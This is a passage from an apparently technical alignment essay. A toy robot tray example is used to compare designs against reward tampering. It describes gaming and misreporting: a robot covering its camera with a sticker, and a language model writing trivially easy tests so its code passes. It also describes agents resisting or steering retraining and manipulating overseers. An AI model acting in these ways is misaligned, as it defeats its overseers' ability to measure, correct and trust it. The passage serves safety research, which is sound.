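A fixed schema can't represent a trick that its designer overlooked. *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent invent new terms while it works. The agent predicts the next state and compares it with what follows. If something changes unexpectedly, it uses a set of templates to build a rule that explains the change, inventing intermediate terms where needed. If a predicted change doesn't happen, it deletes the rule that predicted it. In a lava-crossing game, the agent invented a term corresponding to "moving" and used it in its rules for both movement and death. It reached the goal in its second game, whereas a standard reinforcement-learning agent needed about 130 games.

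The method defines every invented term using terms that people supplied, so if the designer supplied "diamond", the goal keeps its meaning as the vocabulary grows. But the method assumes a deterministic world that the agent can observe completely, and a covered tray breaks that assumption. The agent records the same current state after STICKER alone as after STICKER followed by MAKE, with the sticker on and a reading of 10. Peeling off the sticker then gives a reading of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. No rule that uses only the current record can predict both, so the agent would keep repairing its rules without finding the hidden diamonds.

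In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes hypotheses when a task needs something that the robot's model lacks. Examples are "there may be a plate in the fridge" and "pressing this button may turn on the light". Each hypothesis starts as unknown and can include a condition for checking it, such as standing in front of the open fridge. The planner includes these checks in the plan, and the robot updates its model with the results.

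At the tray, "the lens may be covered" would be a useful hypothesis, which touching the lens could test. But the language model looks for ways to close the gap between the present state and the goal, so it may be more likely to propose that stickers add diamonds than that they cover lenses. A vision-language model carries out the checks, and if it uses the view through the covered lens, it will confirm the false hypothesis. The system treats any hypothesis without a checking condition as true.

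Adding variables for lenses and lamps doesn't change *N*, but revising the definition of "diamond" can change the goal. Suppose the robot learns that its old category contained both diamonds and moissanite, a mineral that looks much like diamond. It can make two diamonds or eight pieces of moissanite per turn, so it makes moissanite if both count and diamonds if only diamonds count. A planner that could choose whichever definition gave it the higher score would choose the broader one and gain six points per turn.

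*Stable Pointers to Value II* proposes relearning the goal from the original examples, but this settles how to classify moissanite only if those examples included it with the correct label. It would be safer to let the schema grow around *N* but have people decide what happens when a new distinction divides *N*. The planner would then lose some of the independence that makes a growing schema attractive.

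### Caution about unfamiliar plans

Pessimistic scoring also makes a planner exploit its model's errors less. The planner keeps every world model that is still reasonably probable and scores each plan by the lowest forecast among them. At *p* = 0.3, one model predicts 10 diamonds from STICKER and another predicts none, so STICKER scores 0. Both models predict 2 diamonds from MAKE, so MAKE scores 2 and the planner chooses it.

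If the planner discards models with a probability below 5 percent, it chooses STICKER only once the false rule's probability exceeds 95 percent. A robot that started at 5 percent and strengthened the rule with each sticker, as in the earlier example, would need more than 360 stickers to reach that threshold, and a pessimistic robot has no reason to apply the first. The method fails if the correct model was never on the planner's list. The robot would also never use a new machine that yields six diamonds with 90 percent probability and none otherwise, because the machine's pessimistic score is 0 even though it produces 5.4 diamonds on average.

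A planner can also choose among ordinary plans instead of searching for the best one. Suppose engineers collect 1,000 plans that people in the workshop might carry out, and one is a trick that the model overrates. A maximizer always picks the trick. A planner that chooses at random from the top 10 percent, called a quantilizer, picks it 1 percent of the time. In general, if tricks make up a share *ε* of ordinary plans, choosing at random from the top share *q* picks a trick with probability at most *ε*/*q*.

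This makes the robot's plans weaker, because it often passes over the best honest one. The risk also accumulates. With a 1 percent chance of a trick per choice, the probability of at least one trick in 100 independent choices is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The method is therefore better suited to settings where a trick wastes a turn than to those where it does lasting damage.

Training can similarly penalize departures from approved behavior, and the effect can be calculated with the formula that Luo and colleagues applied to the drawer experiments. Suppose the robot originally used STICKER in one run out of 1,000 and MAKE in the rest, and the score is the reading. STICKER then rises to about 5 percent of runs at an optimization strength of 0.5, and to about 75 percent at a strength of 1. So a penalty that is adequate at one optimization strength can be much too weak at a slightly higher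 one.

### Judging records, imagined cases and single actions

A score based on the robot's whole history can withhold credit after STICKER, but a mirror held in front of the camera might still score 10. As Everitt and colleagues note, a history-based score can't penalize an agent that has already replaced it with another score, so it also needs one of the protections against retraining.

Demski's imagined worlds without labeling might help a machine determine whether its goal is "diamonds" or "whatever people labeled as diamonds", which records don't help with. If an imagined world contains ten diamonds on a tray and no people, a person would count 10 diamonds, but the count under the wrong hypothesis would be zero. The machine would then choose among hypotheses partly by how well they predict such answers.

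The proposal requires people to understand the situations in the machine's model, which is hard when a neural network has learned that model. A fixed schema makes this easier. Three yes-or-no variables, for a covered lens, fake stones and the presence of a labeler, give only eight combinations, and a person could judge each one. These judgments would fix the meaning of *N* in the planner, but the recognizer would still need to connect that meaning to images.

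People can also judge actions instead of outcomes. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur takes whichever action a person called Hugh would rate most highly. These can be the ratings Hugh would give if he had powerful computers, assistants, hindsight and a lot of time. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions, the system can be much more capable than Hugh. The author expects such an agent to keep most of the benefits of pursuing a goal directly.

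Farquhar and colleagues build a training method around the same idea. At each step, the agent receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Training maximizes only this one-step total, so the agent gains nothing from rewards that its actions set up for later steps.

The effect appears in the tray example if the robot has to print a sticker before using it. Over two turns, PRINT followed by STICKER earns readings of 0 and 10, while two rounds of MAKE earn 2 and 4. An ordinary planner prints the sticker. A planner that looks only one step ahead compares 0 with 2 and makes diamonds, if the overseer sees no special value in printing. If someone leaves a finished sticker beside the tray, using it takes one step and earns 10, compared with 2 for MAKE, so the one-step planner uses the sticker unless the overseer's disapproval subtracts more than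 eight points.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that their agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but acknowledge that it may still manipulate the overseer's present judgment. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write trivially easy tests. With the short-sighted method, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The protection weakens if the overseer waits to see what an action achieves, because an overseer who rates STICKER from the resulting image will approve of it. The method also prevents an agent from learning excellent strategies that no overseer understands. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of that time, whose dangers they considered too limited to justify the loss.

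Replacing a perfect overseer with a learned one is harder. Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behavior and another to predict cheating in Camera Dropbox, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. In the best run, Heath observed no reward hacking, but the agent did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under exact approval. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything has few chances to cheat, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

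The essay *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) explains that an agent that maximizes a person's future approval can earn it by brainwashing them. An agent that instead evaluates plans with the person's present judgment will reject that plan, because the person disapproves of it now. The essay compares this second agent to someone who takes pride in being honest because a person they admire values honesty. They wouldn't enjoy tricking that person into praising their honesty, since they can already imagine the admired person's disapproval.

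No one can inspect the millions of plans an AI considers, so a learned imitation of the overseer has to judge them instead. The essay leaves two problems unsolved: the imitation may come to differ from the overseer, and it can't judge plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

### The case against maximizing evaluations

Most of these designs have the agent search for the plan that its evaluator rates highest. Some alignment researchers argue against building agents this way, however good the evaluator is. Such an agent gains as much from a plan that fools the evaluator as from one that produces diamonds, so it searches for errors in its own evaluator, which has to withstand the search. In their analogy, a child who wants their mother to judge them hardworking has a reason to deceive her, unlike a child who cares about working hard.

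They don't object to planning or comparing plans. A person can think of three plans, rate them and choose the best without searching for the plan with the highest possible rating. An agent that cares about diamonds would try to avoid possible errors in its ratings, because an error could leave it with fewer diamonds.

How many plans the robot considers and where they come from make a large difference in the tray example. In the earlier calculation, a planner that considered 50 tricks, with a 5 percent chance of misjudging each, chose a trick 92 percent of the time. Suppose the robot instead thinks of three plans, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a trick. Its list then has about a 0.3 percent chance of containing a trick, and about a 0.015 percent chance of containing one that the robot misjudges.

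Other researchers reply that this moves the problem to the process that gives the agent its habits and values. If a trainer once mistook pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewarded them, the agent may come to care about pictures, and the few plans it considers will then be ways to produce pictures. They also argue that an evaluator only has to withstand the plans a particular agent can find, not every conceivable plan. And if maximizing agents accomplish more, developers who avoid them may lose to competitors who use them.

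The critics answer that defending an evaluator against every plan wastes effort, and that slightly wrong values may do less harm than a slightly wrong evaluator when an agent searches intensely for plans the evaluator rates highly. Their opponents doubt the second claim, because an agent that wants clear quartz instead of diamonds will pursue quartz just as skillfully.

The criticism applies directly to a robot that maximizes its future reading. It is weaker against a robot that scores plans by its present forecast of *N*, because a sticker doesn't raise that forecast if the model is correct. If the model is imperfect, however, the search still tends to select plans that the model overrates. Limiting the search reduces that risk, even if we don't know how an agent could come to care about diamonds directly.

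The table shows which faults each design addresses. "Yes" means the design removes the fault under the assumptions described above, and "partly" means it makes the fault less likely or addresses it only in some cases.

| Design | Score rewards readings | False rule in the model | Glass read as diamond | Wrong goal learned from labels | Robot resists or steers retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
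| Variables for lens and fakes | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Scale under the tray | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Planning that ignores retraining | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Labels as given under a safe policy | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Only actions that fit beliefs about the goal | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Schema that grows | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Pessimistic scoring | No | Partly | No | No | No |
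| Choosing among ordinary plans | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Score based on the whole history | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Judgments of imagined cases | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Approval of single actions, short-sighted training | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
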